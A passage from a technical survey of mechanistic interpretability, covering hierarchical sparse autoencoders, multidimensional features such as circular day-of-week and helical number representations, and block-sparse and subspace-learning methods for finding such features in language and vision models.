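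The hierarchical SAE had the opposite problem. Its parents and children were active together as designed, but it scored near zero on whether children are more specific than their parents, while random pairs would score 0.5. Many child latents responded to images with no recognisable theme. One parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either. Grandien and colleagues attribute this mainly to the poor quality of the child latents. The hierarchical SAE also left more variance unexplained than the ordinary SAE with all three models, whereas Muchane and colleagues report gains for text.

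Matching pursuit left the least unexplained but produced no graph for CLIP. The graph depends on similar latents being active together, which matching pursuit probably prevents by subtracting each latent's contribution. When Grandien and colleagues linked latents by another similarity measure, matching pursuit did produce a graph, but only 3 per cent of its children were more specific than their parents.

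The variant with nested sparsity looks the most successful, with over a thousand latents at the third level or deeper. In one of its families, chickens come under birds and divide into roosters, hens and eggs. But about 1,700 of its latents overlapped heavily with a sibling (both were active on more than half of the images that activated either), so many of the deeper branches may be near-duplicates.

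Every SAE design with a graph also showed what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which a parent latent such as "dog" stays on when a child latent such as "corgi" is active, but weakens as the child gets stronger. The correlation between parents and their children was positive on average in all of these SAEs, but it was negative in a substantial number of families in each. The usual absorption score would miss this if it is based only on whether a latent fires.

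The table also shows how much the hierarchy depends on the SAE. All five rows describe the same encoder, yet the number of latents at the third level or deeper ranges from 0 to 1,147. The differences between designs were also broadly similar across the three models, so Grandien and colleagues infer that the main problems come from how the SAEs are trained. The number of levels is therefore better evidence about the SAE than about CLIP. Better evidence about the encoder would be a particular parent-child relation that recurs across designs, or a grouping that reflects how the encoder was trained. For example, one family from CLIP has a parent for "pool" that covers both swimming pools and billiards. The two look quite different but share an English word, and CLIP learned from images paired with text.

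These scores are limited because they measure image similarity with an encoder's embeddings instead of human judgement. The graphs also rely on joint activation, which Cao and colleagues showed can link unrelated latents. Grandien and colleagues recommend inspecting the results by hand as well.

None of these scores shows that a network *uses* "dog" when it processes a corgi. The closest evidence comes from Bussmann and colleagues, who removed the latents for one concept and measured how well classifiers still worked. With Matryoshka SAEs, this harmed classification of that concept and affected other concepts less than it did with other designs. But the classifiers were separate models trained for the test, so the result shows how well the latents isolate information, not how the language model uses it. A more direct test would remove the dog direction while the model processes text about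 a corgi. If the network itself uses the hierarchy, the model should get worse at predicting general dog traits, such as barking, but should still predict traits specific to corgis, such as short legs.

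## Features that need more than one dimension

An SAE latent has a single direction, whether it represents all dogs or only corgis. One direction may not be enough to represent a feature whose values have an order or a shape. The usual example is the days of the week, whose representations form a circle in several language models.

### Seven days on a circle

Number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) and give day k the coordinates

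(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

| Day | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first number is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. The second number differs for every day, but Thursday's value falls between Monday's and Tuesday's, and Tuesday and Wednesday are only 0.19 apart, so a little noise would make them hard to tell apart. With both numbers, neighbouring days are always 0.87 apart.

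The pair also makes it easy to count forward. Moving ahead n days is a rotation by θ = 2πn/7:

new first = first · cos θ − second · sin θ

new second = first · sin θ + second · cos θ

Each new number depends on both old ones, so neither axis is a self-contained part of the calculation. An SAE could still describe the circle with seven monosemantic latents, one for each day, but a list of them would leave out the fact that Tuesday follows Monday.

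### When a feature can't be split

We can write any two-dimensional feature as two separate numbers, so we need a rule for when the numbers belong together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns d numbers to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts a and b in one of these ways:

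- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- **Mixture:** the inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap, and in one group b is always zero, so the feature has fewer dimensions there. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction and only one breed is active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each.

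The separability index uses mutual information, which is the number of bits that one part reveals about the other:

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The mutual information is zero if the parts are independent. For a two-dimensional feature, the procedure centres and rescales the points, tries 1,000 rotations of the axes, sorts the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each rotation, and computes the mutual information from the share of points in each cell. The index is the lowest value found, so a low index means the feature is nearly separable. For seven equally common days at the exact positions in the table, the lowest possible value is 1.95 bits. That is a large share of the 2.81 bits needed to identify a day, so the circle is far from separable.

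The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow strip around a straight line:

mixture index = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

Here f is the feature's value, v and c set the line's angle and position, and ε sets the strip's width relative to the typical distance of the points from the line. Engels and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and search for the best line by gradient descent. A high index suggests a mixture, because many of the points lie close to a line.

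### Circles among SAE latents

Engels and colleagues then used SAEs to look for irreducible features. An SAE could rebuild a circle from two latents, but both would have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large dictionary should instead spread many latents around the circle, each with a direction similar to its neighbours'. Their search therefore had three steps:

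1. Group latents whose directions have high cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild the activations using only the latents in one group.
3. Find the directions along which the rebuilt activations vary most, called principal components, and compute both indices in planes formed by successive pairs of them.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" divided about 25,000 latents for GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and ranked the groups by separability index × (1 − mixture index). The days of the week came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. All three formed circles in calendar order. The paper also inspected about 2,000 groups in Mistral 7B, a larger language model, and found circles for days and months, but no other features that were obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

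They say they don't know why they found so few. Most such features might have more than two dimensions, the grouping might miss some, they might have failed to interpret others, or there might not be many.

### Changing the day inside the network

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. They then took the activation at the word for the starting day, replaced its two coordinates on the circle with those of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

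They measured the effect in logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit was on average 2.58 higher than the original answer's, or odds of about 13 to 1 for the new answer. With the plane they had found from SAE latents, the difference was 2.01, or odds of about 7 to 1.

These interventions show that the circle encodes the starting day, but not that the model then rotates around it to reach the answer. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer in later layers of Mistral, and suggested that the model might calculate with angles.

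### Adding on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make a similar proposal for ordinary addition. They model the activation for a number a as a fixed linear function of

[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with one cosine and one sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix. The circle with T = 10 represents the last digit, so 27 and 47 share a point on it, and the linear term helps to tell them apart. (For T = 2 the sine is always zero, so being odd or even needs only one dimension.)

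The helix was tested in the language model GPT-J by running the model on an addition problem, a + b, and then on another problem with a different first number. In the second run, the first number's activation was replaced with the helix's prediction for a, to measure how much this raised the logit of the first problem's answer. The same measurement was made with three other replacements: the true activation for a, its first nine principal components, and a polynomial in a.

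| Replacement | a + b | a divided by 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

The helix works very well for addition, where it beats nine principal components, which capture as much of the activation's variation as possible. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the result isn't just due to the helix formula's flexibility. But the helix does worse than the principal components on multiplication and division, so it probably leaves out some of the model's information about numbers.

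Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that a helix for a + b fits the activations at the last token in GPT-J and two other models. They concluded that the models add by rotating the helices for a and b, like the hand of a clock.

### Which circle does the adding?

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating straight from August to February on the circle of months. Distributed alignment search showed that the model combines the two inputs at layer 18 of the last token, but a circle for the answer doesn't appear there until layers 22 to 25.

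They also copied the relevant subspace from month questions into ordinary addition prompts. The model then gave the expected sum or, oddly, the sum plus 100 in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never gave a month. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September.

Much of the adding depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups that write to circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. No group writes to a circle with a period of 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues could also use circles learned from ordinary addition to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, although they had to amplify the changes tenfold.

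This fits the earlier interventions, because changing the starting day on its circle would also change the number the model later adds. The model does compute with multidimensional features, but it doesn't add with the circle that was easiest to see. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B in this way and warn that other models may work differently.

A calendar circle can also arise for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) note that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them, and prove that this symmetry produces circles in word-embedding models, which represent each word as a vector. Finding a circle is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it to compute, unless researchers also test this by intervening on the circle.

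### Counting characters before a line break

Some of the best evidence that a model computes with a curved feature comes from another task, predicting whether the next word will fit on the line when text has a fixed line width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model's average activations for counts of 1 to 150 characters so far lie along a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variance takes six dimensions. The count can look one-dimensional because a linear probe, which reads a number from one direction, predicted it with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect).

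Removing those six dimensions greatly changed the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing only the count within them changed where the model broke the line.

The curve is useful because the model has to compare the count with the line width. Attention heads compare vectors by taking dot products. If each quantity were a single number, the dot product would be their product, which doesn't peak when they match. For two points on a circle,

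(cos α, sin α) · (cos β, sin β) = cos(α − β)

which is largest when the angles are equal. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one counting curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset, so that the dot product is large when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate.

Ten dictionary latents can also describe the same representation, each active over a range of counts that usually overlaps with its neighbours' ranges. Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two views of one object. They found the latents useful for discovering the mechanism, but the curve explains the comparison with fewer pieces. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that open models have latents with similar hill-shaped responses, and that automatic descriptions of these latents often miss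 their role in counting.

### A ring or seven spokes

A count can take many values along its curve, but it is less clear whether the points between two days of the week, such as Monday and Tuesday, represent anything. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along the ring made the model's answers pass through the days in order, while moving it in a straight line made them jump between days that aren't neighbours.

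Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the smooth change depends on intervening close to the output. When they moved the activation at layer 2, the model's behaviour changed little while the activation was near any one day and quickly between days.

They also retested Engels and colleagues' earlier finding that "very early" moves a day towards the previous day and "very late" moves it towards the next. Clock times did move the days in this way, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the plane of the ring changed it by one to two hours.

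Making prompts uncertain between two days didn't fill the gaps either. As a prompt became less certain, the activations moved along one day's spoke towards the centre. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that each context caused in all seven days.

This is good evidence against reading the ring as a continuous clock, but it doesn't show that the space between the named points is entirely empty. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete, so a concept like colour might behave differently.

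Their result creates a problem for the definition, because if each day is a separate spoke and only one is active at a time, the feature is a mixture and therefore reducible. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the circular days and months as a counterexample to the claim that all features are directions. If the days were seven spokes, they would be a weaker counterexample, because each day would have its own direction, though their arrangement would still need two dimensions.

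The mixture index can't easily settle this. For seven exact points, a line through two of them gives an index of 2/7, or about 29 per cent. For points spread evenly around a whole circle, the strip that captures the most points at ε = 0.1 contains about 22 per cent of them. At ε = 0.01 the circle's index falls to about 7 per cent while that of the seven points stays the same, but noise in real activations would move points into and out of such a narrow strip.

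### Trivial subspaces and imperfect tests

If a goal allows subspaces as units, we could trivially satisfy it by calling the whole activation space one feature. The definition excludes this if the space contains two independent features, because a rotation then separates them. It also answers the objection that we can write any subspace as a list of directions, because it counts the parts as separate features only if they are independent or don't occur together.

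The tests are much weaker than the definition. They work only on planes, so Engels and colleagues average scores over several planes, and the six-dimensional character count can't be scored directly. The separability index uses a grid of 1,600 cells, so with only a few hundred points, many occupied cells contain a single point, which can make independent parts look related. Even latitude and longitude probably aren't independent in real text, because the places people write about cluster on certain continents.

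The result also depends on choices that the definition leaves open. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of reducibility given by their indices may be subjective. When they combined the two indices differently, the months fell from 28th to 105th place. The similarity threshold used to group latents also matters, since a loose one puts nearly all of them in one group and a strict one leaves each on its own.

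Statistical independence can also separate things that a network uses together. If all numbers from 0 to 99 are equally common, knowing whether a number is odd doesn't help predict its remainder after division by 5. The parts of the helix with T = 2 and T = 5 are therefore independent, yet together they determine the last digit.

Engels and colleagues considered another definition, based on interventions, in which a subspace qualifies if swapping its contents between any two prompts swaps the model's answers. It is minimal if no smaller subspace qualifies. The whole activation space qualifies but usually isn't minimal. In our example, suppose the model reads the day from the angle. Replacing only Tuesday's second number with Saturday's gives (0.62, −0.97), which is closest to Sunday, so the second axis doesn't qualify on its own. Replacing both numbers gives Saturday. They didn't adopt this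 as their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, which limits it to testing subspaces for a known task rather than finding features when no task is specified.

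## Learning subspaces without labels

Researchers who already know the task can find a subspace by intervening on it, as they did with the days of the week. To find subspaces when nobody has named the concepts in advance, they need an assumption about how a network combines them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose one that they call an additive mixture of manifolds. A manifold here is a smooth shape with few dimensions, such as a line, a circle or a curved sheet. Each concept has its own manifold, and an activation is the sum of one point from each manifold whose concept is present:

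x = Σ mᵢ, summed over the few concepts i that are present, with mᵢ a point on manifold Mᵢ

For a sentence about a cold Tuesday, the activation might be a point on the circle of days plus a point near one end of a temperature line. If every manifold is a ray starting at zero, the mixture reduces to the usual picture in which each feature is a direction. Bhalla and colleagues use the mixture as a model and don't claim that real networks satisfy it exactly.

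### Capture, tiling and dilution

An SAE could represent the circle of days in at least three ways:

- **Capture:** the same two latents are active for every day, and their two values give the position on the circle.
- **Shattering:** there are seven latents, one for each day, and only one is active at a time.
- **Dilution:** there are, say, twenty latents, of which five are active for Tuesday and a partly different five for Wednesday.

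Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which latents cover different regions of the manifold. All three arrangements can rebuild the circle accurately, so reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them.

An SAE captures a manifold at precision ε if one fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it with an error of at most ε. The group can't have more latents than the number of dimensions in the subspace containing the manifold. A circle needs only one coordinate, the angle, but it lies in a two-dimensional subspace, so its group can have up to two latents.

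Bhalla and colleagues prove a condition under which capture must happen. Suppose the manifold's subspace has k dimensions and the dictionary contains k latents whose directions span exactly that subspace. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. If the reconstruction error is small and

μ < 1 / (2k − 1)

then those k latents capture the manifold, with an error proportional to the reconstruction error. For a circle, every pair of directions must have a similarity below 1/3, and for a six-dimensional curve the limit is 1/11. Real dictionaries, with their families of similar latents, probably break this condition.

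The proof also assumes an idealised decoder that picks latents one at a time by matching pursuit and can give them negative values. The ReLU in an ordinary SAE prevents negative values, so two perpendicular directions can reach only a quarter of the plane, and a full circle around zero takes at least three latents. The theorem does not show that training will find the right directions.

There are reasons to expect that it won't. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how many directions an SAE needs if it can use only k latents at a time on a feature with d dimensions. When k is smaller than d, the number grows at least in proportion to

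(t / ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the feature's length and ε the largest error we accept. If an SAE can use only one latent at a time on a circle, it needs 16 evenly spaced lines through the centre to keep the error below 10 per cent, and 32 to keep it below 5 per cent. With two latents at a time, two directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction.

Even then, an L1 penalty favours more directions, because the penalty is smaller when a single latent points straight at an activation than when two latents add up to it. It favours one latent for a common pair of features for the same reason. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a feature spread evenly over a sphere and a sufficiently small penalty, adding any new direction inside the subspace lowers the best achievable loss. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

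### From synthetic shapes to Llama

Bhalla and colleagues tested their account on artificial 128-dimensional activations, each the sum of points from four of 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied the number of active latents from 3 to 25. With very few active, the SAE split each manifold across latents that it also used for unrelated manifolds. With an intermediate number, a small group of latents spanned each manifold, and with many, the representation became diluted.

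Capture was best at about four active latents, fewer than one would expect. Four of these manifolds together span ten or eleven dimensions on average, so an SAE with four active latents can't fully represent all of them.

They then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and looked at concepts such as ages, temperatures, colours and years. For each concept, they added latents one by one, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions that the concept's manifold occupies, which is the pattern of dilution. In the case of years, some latents were active once every ten years and so tracked the last digit, while others tracked the decade. Each latent has a short description, but the sequence of years is visible only when the latents are viewed together.

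Bhalla and colleagues also moved Llama's activations step by step between the averages for neighbouring values, such as one range of temperatures and the next. The probabilities of words like "chilly", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly, which they show as curves without a score. The path came from the principal components of the raw activations, so the experiment supports the claim that the layout affects the output but doesn't test steering with SAE latents. They intervened at layer 19, in the second half of the network, and Gupta and colleagues found for the days of the week that smooth changes can depend on intervening late.

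If latents tile a manifold, we may be able to regroup them after training. Engels and colleagues did this by cosine similarity, but that method would miss a captured circle, whose two latents may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted an Ising model, which estimates a link between each pair of latents: how much one latent's activity raises or lowers the chance that the other is active, given all the rest. These links should be positive under capture, negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution. In a small test with nine latents from three known manifolds, the links separated the three groups and cosine similarity did not. A simpler measure, how often one latent is active when another is, worked about as well. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping a workaround, because latents with mixed roles blur the pattern.

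### Selecting whole blocks

A more direct approach is to make the subspace the unit from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this with block-sparse featurizers, which have a dictionary of G blocks with b directions each. A block contributes b numbers when it is active and nothing when it is off:

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g, summed over the active blocks g

The matrix D_g holds the block's directions, and z_g holds its b numbers, which can be negative. Suppose that each manifold lies in a b-dimensional subspace, that blocks switch on independently, that an active block's values are equally likely anywhere within a ball, and that the noise is Gaussian. The most probable values for the blocks are then those that minimise

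½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

λ = σ² ln[V(1 − π)/π]

Here σ² is the noise variance, π is the probability that a block is active, and V is the volume of the ball. The rarer a block or the noisier the activation, the more the block must reduce the error before it is worth switching on. Once it is on, its values add no further penalty, so sparsity applies to the choice of concepts and not to the position within a concept's subspace.

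The featurizer chooses blocks by comparing their norms, ‖z_g‖. A block with values (3, 4) has a norm of 5. If we rotate the axes inside the block so that one points at the activation, the values become (5, 0), but the norm is still 5. Because the norm doesn't depend on the axes, the unit is the subspace itself. An L1 penalty would fall from 7 to 5, and so favour the rotated axes. Fel and colleagues interpret a block by choosing new axes with principal component analysis, then reading the block's norm as the strength of the concept and its position as the variety.

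Finding the best set of blocks exactly is intractable in general, so they tried three approximations:

- The **vanilla** version learns a separate encoder and decoder and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms.
- The **Grassmannian** version also keeps the k largest, but it makes the directions in each block perpendicular and uses the same directions to encode and decode.
- The **Group Lasso** version subtracts a learned threshold from each block's norm, switches off any block that doesn't exceed it, and penalises the sum of the norms instead of the number of active blocks.

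They tested these on synthetic data with 128 known features, half straight lines and half curved, with four present at a time. For each feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted its presence and measured how much of the feature's contribution that block alone could rebuild. The three versions had average R² values of 0.93 to 0.97. A least-squares fit given the list of features present reached 0.99, and a TopK SAE reached about 0.53, although it could use as many latents as the feature had dimensions.

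A mixture of factor analysers, another method with multidimensional units, scored only 0.38. It assigns each activation to one subspace, so it can't represent a sum of several. When Fel and colleagues added up its learned subspaces instead of choosing one, the score rose to 0.88. The data follow the model that block sparsity assumes, and each score comes from the method's best settings, so these results show how well blocks can do when that assumption is true.

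The vision model Inception v1 provides evidence from a real network. Earlier researchers had found neurons and SAE latents in it that each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations. A single 16-dimensional block responded to curves across all these orientations. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, a component that traced a circle once accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in the block's contribution. A second component, which traced a circle twice, accounted for 18 per cent, and a third, which traced a circle three times, accounted for 12 per cent. The second component is the same for a curve and its upside-down version, which may explain why some neurons don't distinguish the two. In a control that replaced everything except the first component with noise, the second and third each accounted for only 0.04 per cent of the variance.

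### How wide a block should be

Measuring sparsity by the number of active blocks allows a trivial solution, because one block as wide as the activation can reconstruct every activation. Reconstruction quality can't be used to rule this out, since it improves as blocks get wider. Fel and colleagues therefore chose the block width by description length, which counts the bits needed to encode which blocks are active, their values, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary.

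Blocks shorten the description mainly by reducing the bits needed to identify what is active. Identifying 48 active latents out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits, while identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192, with three directions each, takes about 164. In both cases, 48 values must also be sent. Using wider blocks reduces the error but adds values to send, so the total description should be shortest at some intermediate width.

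To decide how much error to allow, Fel and colleagues rounded the activations of the vision model DINOv3 more and more coarsely and measured its performance. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until R² fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9. They then trained 288 dictionaries. At the 0.8 level, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. The vanilla version did best with blocks of one to three, so single directions were sometimes the best choice. The differences between neighbouring block sizes were small, and they are more confident in the general advantage of blocks than in any exact size.

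The comparison holds the number of blocks fixed, so a dictionary with three-dimensional blocks has three times as many directions as one with one-dimensional blocks. The bit count accounts for the extra directions, but a one-dimensional dictionary with the same number of directions might reduce the difference.

They also measured how many of its dimensions a block uses. Their main measure, the stable rank, compares the total variation in a block's values with the variation along its strongest direction. It levelled off at around three even when blocks had 16 dimensions, so they conclude that DINOv3's features are on average roughly three-dimensional. This conclusion depends on the measure. The effective rank gives more weight to weak directions, and by that measure the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about ten of their 16 dimensions (about 60 to 66 per cent). A typical block may therefore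 have a few strong directions and several weaker ones, with no obvious cutoff between them.

### Penalising the rank of each block

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity in this form doesn't suit language, but Dalili and Mahdavi report some success with a similar design. Their Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) also keeps the blocks with the largest norms, and adds a penalty on the dimensions that each block uses:

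loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_g ‖D_g E_g‖₊

E_g is the block's encoder and D_g its decoder. ‖·‖₊ is the nuclear norm, which adds up the singular values, or how strongly the encoder and decoder together pass on each direction. Every direction a block uses adds to the penalty, so training can shrink unneeded ones.

This penalty also discourages splitting a feature across blocks. If two blocks each handle half of a circle, both still need two dimensions, so the penalty applies to four directions instead of two. For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, with one active block and a small enough penalty, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that every best solution uses one block that spans exactly the feature's subspace. They do not prove this for activations that combine several features.

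The widths adapt only partly in practice. On synthetic data, the penalty reduced the effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still well above the ideal of 1. Blocks for eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9.

On GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi compared 4,096 blocks of width six with three kinds of SAE that had the same total number of directions. About 120 values were active at a time in each. The table gives the best SAE score for each measure:

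| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, compared with zeroing | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automated explanation | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The concept families include weekdays, countries and colours. The absorption score for families favours blocks because it treats a whole block as one unit but scores each SAE latent separately. Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday a text mentions, is a fairer comparison because the classifier uses at most six values in either case. The blocks' gains come with worse reconstruction, and one description may fit a block less well because it has to cover several related meanings.

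Dalili and Mahdavi also intervened on Mistral 7B. Removing the subspace of a month block lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent in prompts that called for a month. In other prompts, adding a vector from that subspace raised this probability from 5.6 to 78.7 per cent, whereas random vectors and vectors from the weekday block never raised it above 8.3 per cent. The subspace clearly affects whether the model names a month, but this test doesn't show that positions within the subspace determine which month it names.

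### Rotating the space into independent parts

Block dictionaries can have far more blocks than the activation has dimensions. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, instead divide the activation space into perpendicular parts that stay the same for every input. They assume that features form groups with at most one member present at a time. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". They also assume that different groups vary independently.

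The method learns a rotation and then splits the rotated coordinates into consecutive parts. Within each part, it finds every activation's nearest neighbour and adjusts the rotation to reduce the distance between them. If a part contains only one group of features, its points lie along a few lines and have close neighbours. If it mixes two groups, the points spread out over planes and their neighbours are further away.

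We can also describe this in terms of information. The total correlation measures how much the parts depend on one another:

total correlation = Σₛ H(hₛ) − H(h)

A rotation doesn't change the entropy H(h) of the whole activation h, so lowering the entropy H(hₛ) of the parts hₛ makes them more independent. The distance between neighbours is a rough stand-in for entropy.

To choose the widths, Huang and Hahn start with many small parts, estimate the mutual information between pairs during training, and merge any pair above a threshold. The result depends on that threshold. If the threshold is too low, nearly all the parts merge, and a single part containing the whole space trivially has no other part to depend on. Like the tests for irreducible features, the method can also separate quantities that a network uses together.

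In a toy network that stored two groups of twenty features in twelve dimensions, the method recovered the two six-dimensional subspaces almost perfectly. Huang and Hahn then ran five tests on GPT-2 small, using circuits from earlier studies. They swapped one subspace at a time between inputs and measured how concentrated the effect was in a single subspace, on a scale where 0 means evenly spread and values near 1 mean highly concentrated. The method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for the best baseline. However, that baseline scored higher on two of the five tests before the scores were adjusted for subspace size. The learned subspaces resemble the variables in causal abstraction more than SAE latents do, and finding them does not require proposing an algorithm first.

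### Blocks that split and merge features

Learning blocks directly doesn't guarantee one block per feature. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested the Grassmannian version on synthetic data much like that of Fel and colleagues, using 256 three-dimensional blocks for 128 features. Four features were present and four blocks active at a time, which should suit the method. The average R² was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an SAE and 0.65 for the SAE with its latents regrouped after training. When some features tended to occur together, the blocks still scored 0.77, but the best regrouping fell to 0.59.

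The blocks' score is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues report. Part of the gap may come from settings, since Fel and colleagues give the best result from a sweep.

Across ten random starts, one block almost always recovered each line, sphere, helix and torus, but the results for circles, disks and rolled-up sheets varied. A feature needed one block, two blocks, or more than eight to exceed an R² of 0.8. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one run, so the method can recover all of the shapes. Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 didn't prevent features from splitting across blocks. Allowing more blocks to be active at a time made splitting worse, and every feature split when eight were active.

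When a feature splits this way, the two blocks usually cover nearly perpendicular directions of it, whereas the latents that tile a feature in an SAE cover different regions of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs of blocks through training. Both blocks in a pair began to respond to the feature at about the same time, and their subspaces grew more alike until they overlapped about twice as much as random ones, then moved apart. The researchers suspect that each block learns mainly from the inputs on which it is active, which amplifies the differences between the two, but they say they don't fully understand the process.

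Jerpelea and Ananthram use this pattern in a new selection rule called Tournament Top-K. For each input, the rule goes through the blocks from the largest norm down and skips any block whose overlap with an already selected one is above 0.1. Each skip counts as a win for the selected block. If two blocks share a feature, skipping one forces the other to reconstruct the whole feature alone, so over many inputs they become more alike. Once their overlap passes 0.5, the block with more wins excludes the other every time they compete from then on. The contests start only after about 16 passes through the data, because many blocks overlap early in training and later settle on different features. On the synthetic data with correlated features, this rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. They don't report a test on a real network.

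Fixed widths cause the opposite problem, merging separate features into one block. Some three-dimensional blocks contained as many as three separate straight-line features. The penalty on active blocks helps explain this, because three features that occur together count as three active blocks if each has its own block, but as one if they share a block. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, such a block is reducible whenever its features are independent.

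As a remedy, Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed the widths, using 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks. Selecting active blocks by norm favoured the wide ones, because more dimensions usually give a larger norm, while dividing each norm by the square root of the width favoured the narrow ones. Penalizing each dimension also failed, as did replacing the fixed number of active blocks with learned thresholds. They calculated that a good assignment of features to blocks would have a lower loss than equal widths, but training never reached it. A feature settles in a block during the first few passes, and moving it later would raise the loss for a long time.

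Splitting also occurred in real vision models. Tests that removed blocks trained on DINOv3 and CLIP showed that most features were spread over several blocks, and it took removing quite a few at once to see an effect.

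## Sparse connections between features

Counting active latents or blocks shows how compactly a dictionary describes one layer, but not how that layer's features produce those of the next. Suppose ten units are active in each of two consecutive layers. There are 100 connections if every later unit depends on every earlier one, but there could be only 15. L0 is 10 in both layers either way, but the computation is much easier to follow with 15 connections. Some researchers therefore look for units with few connections between them, even if this requires more active units.

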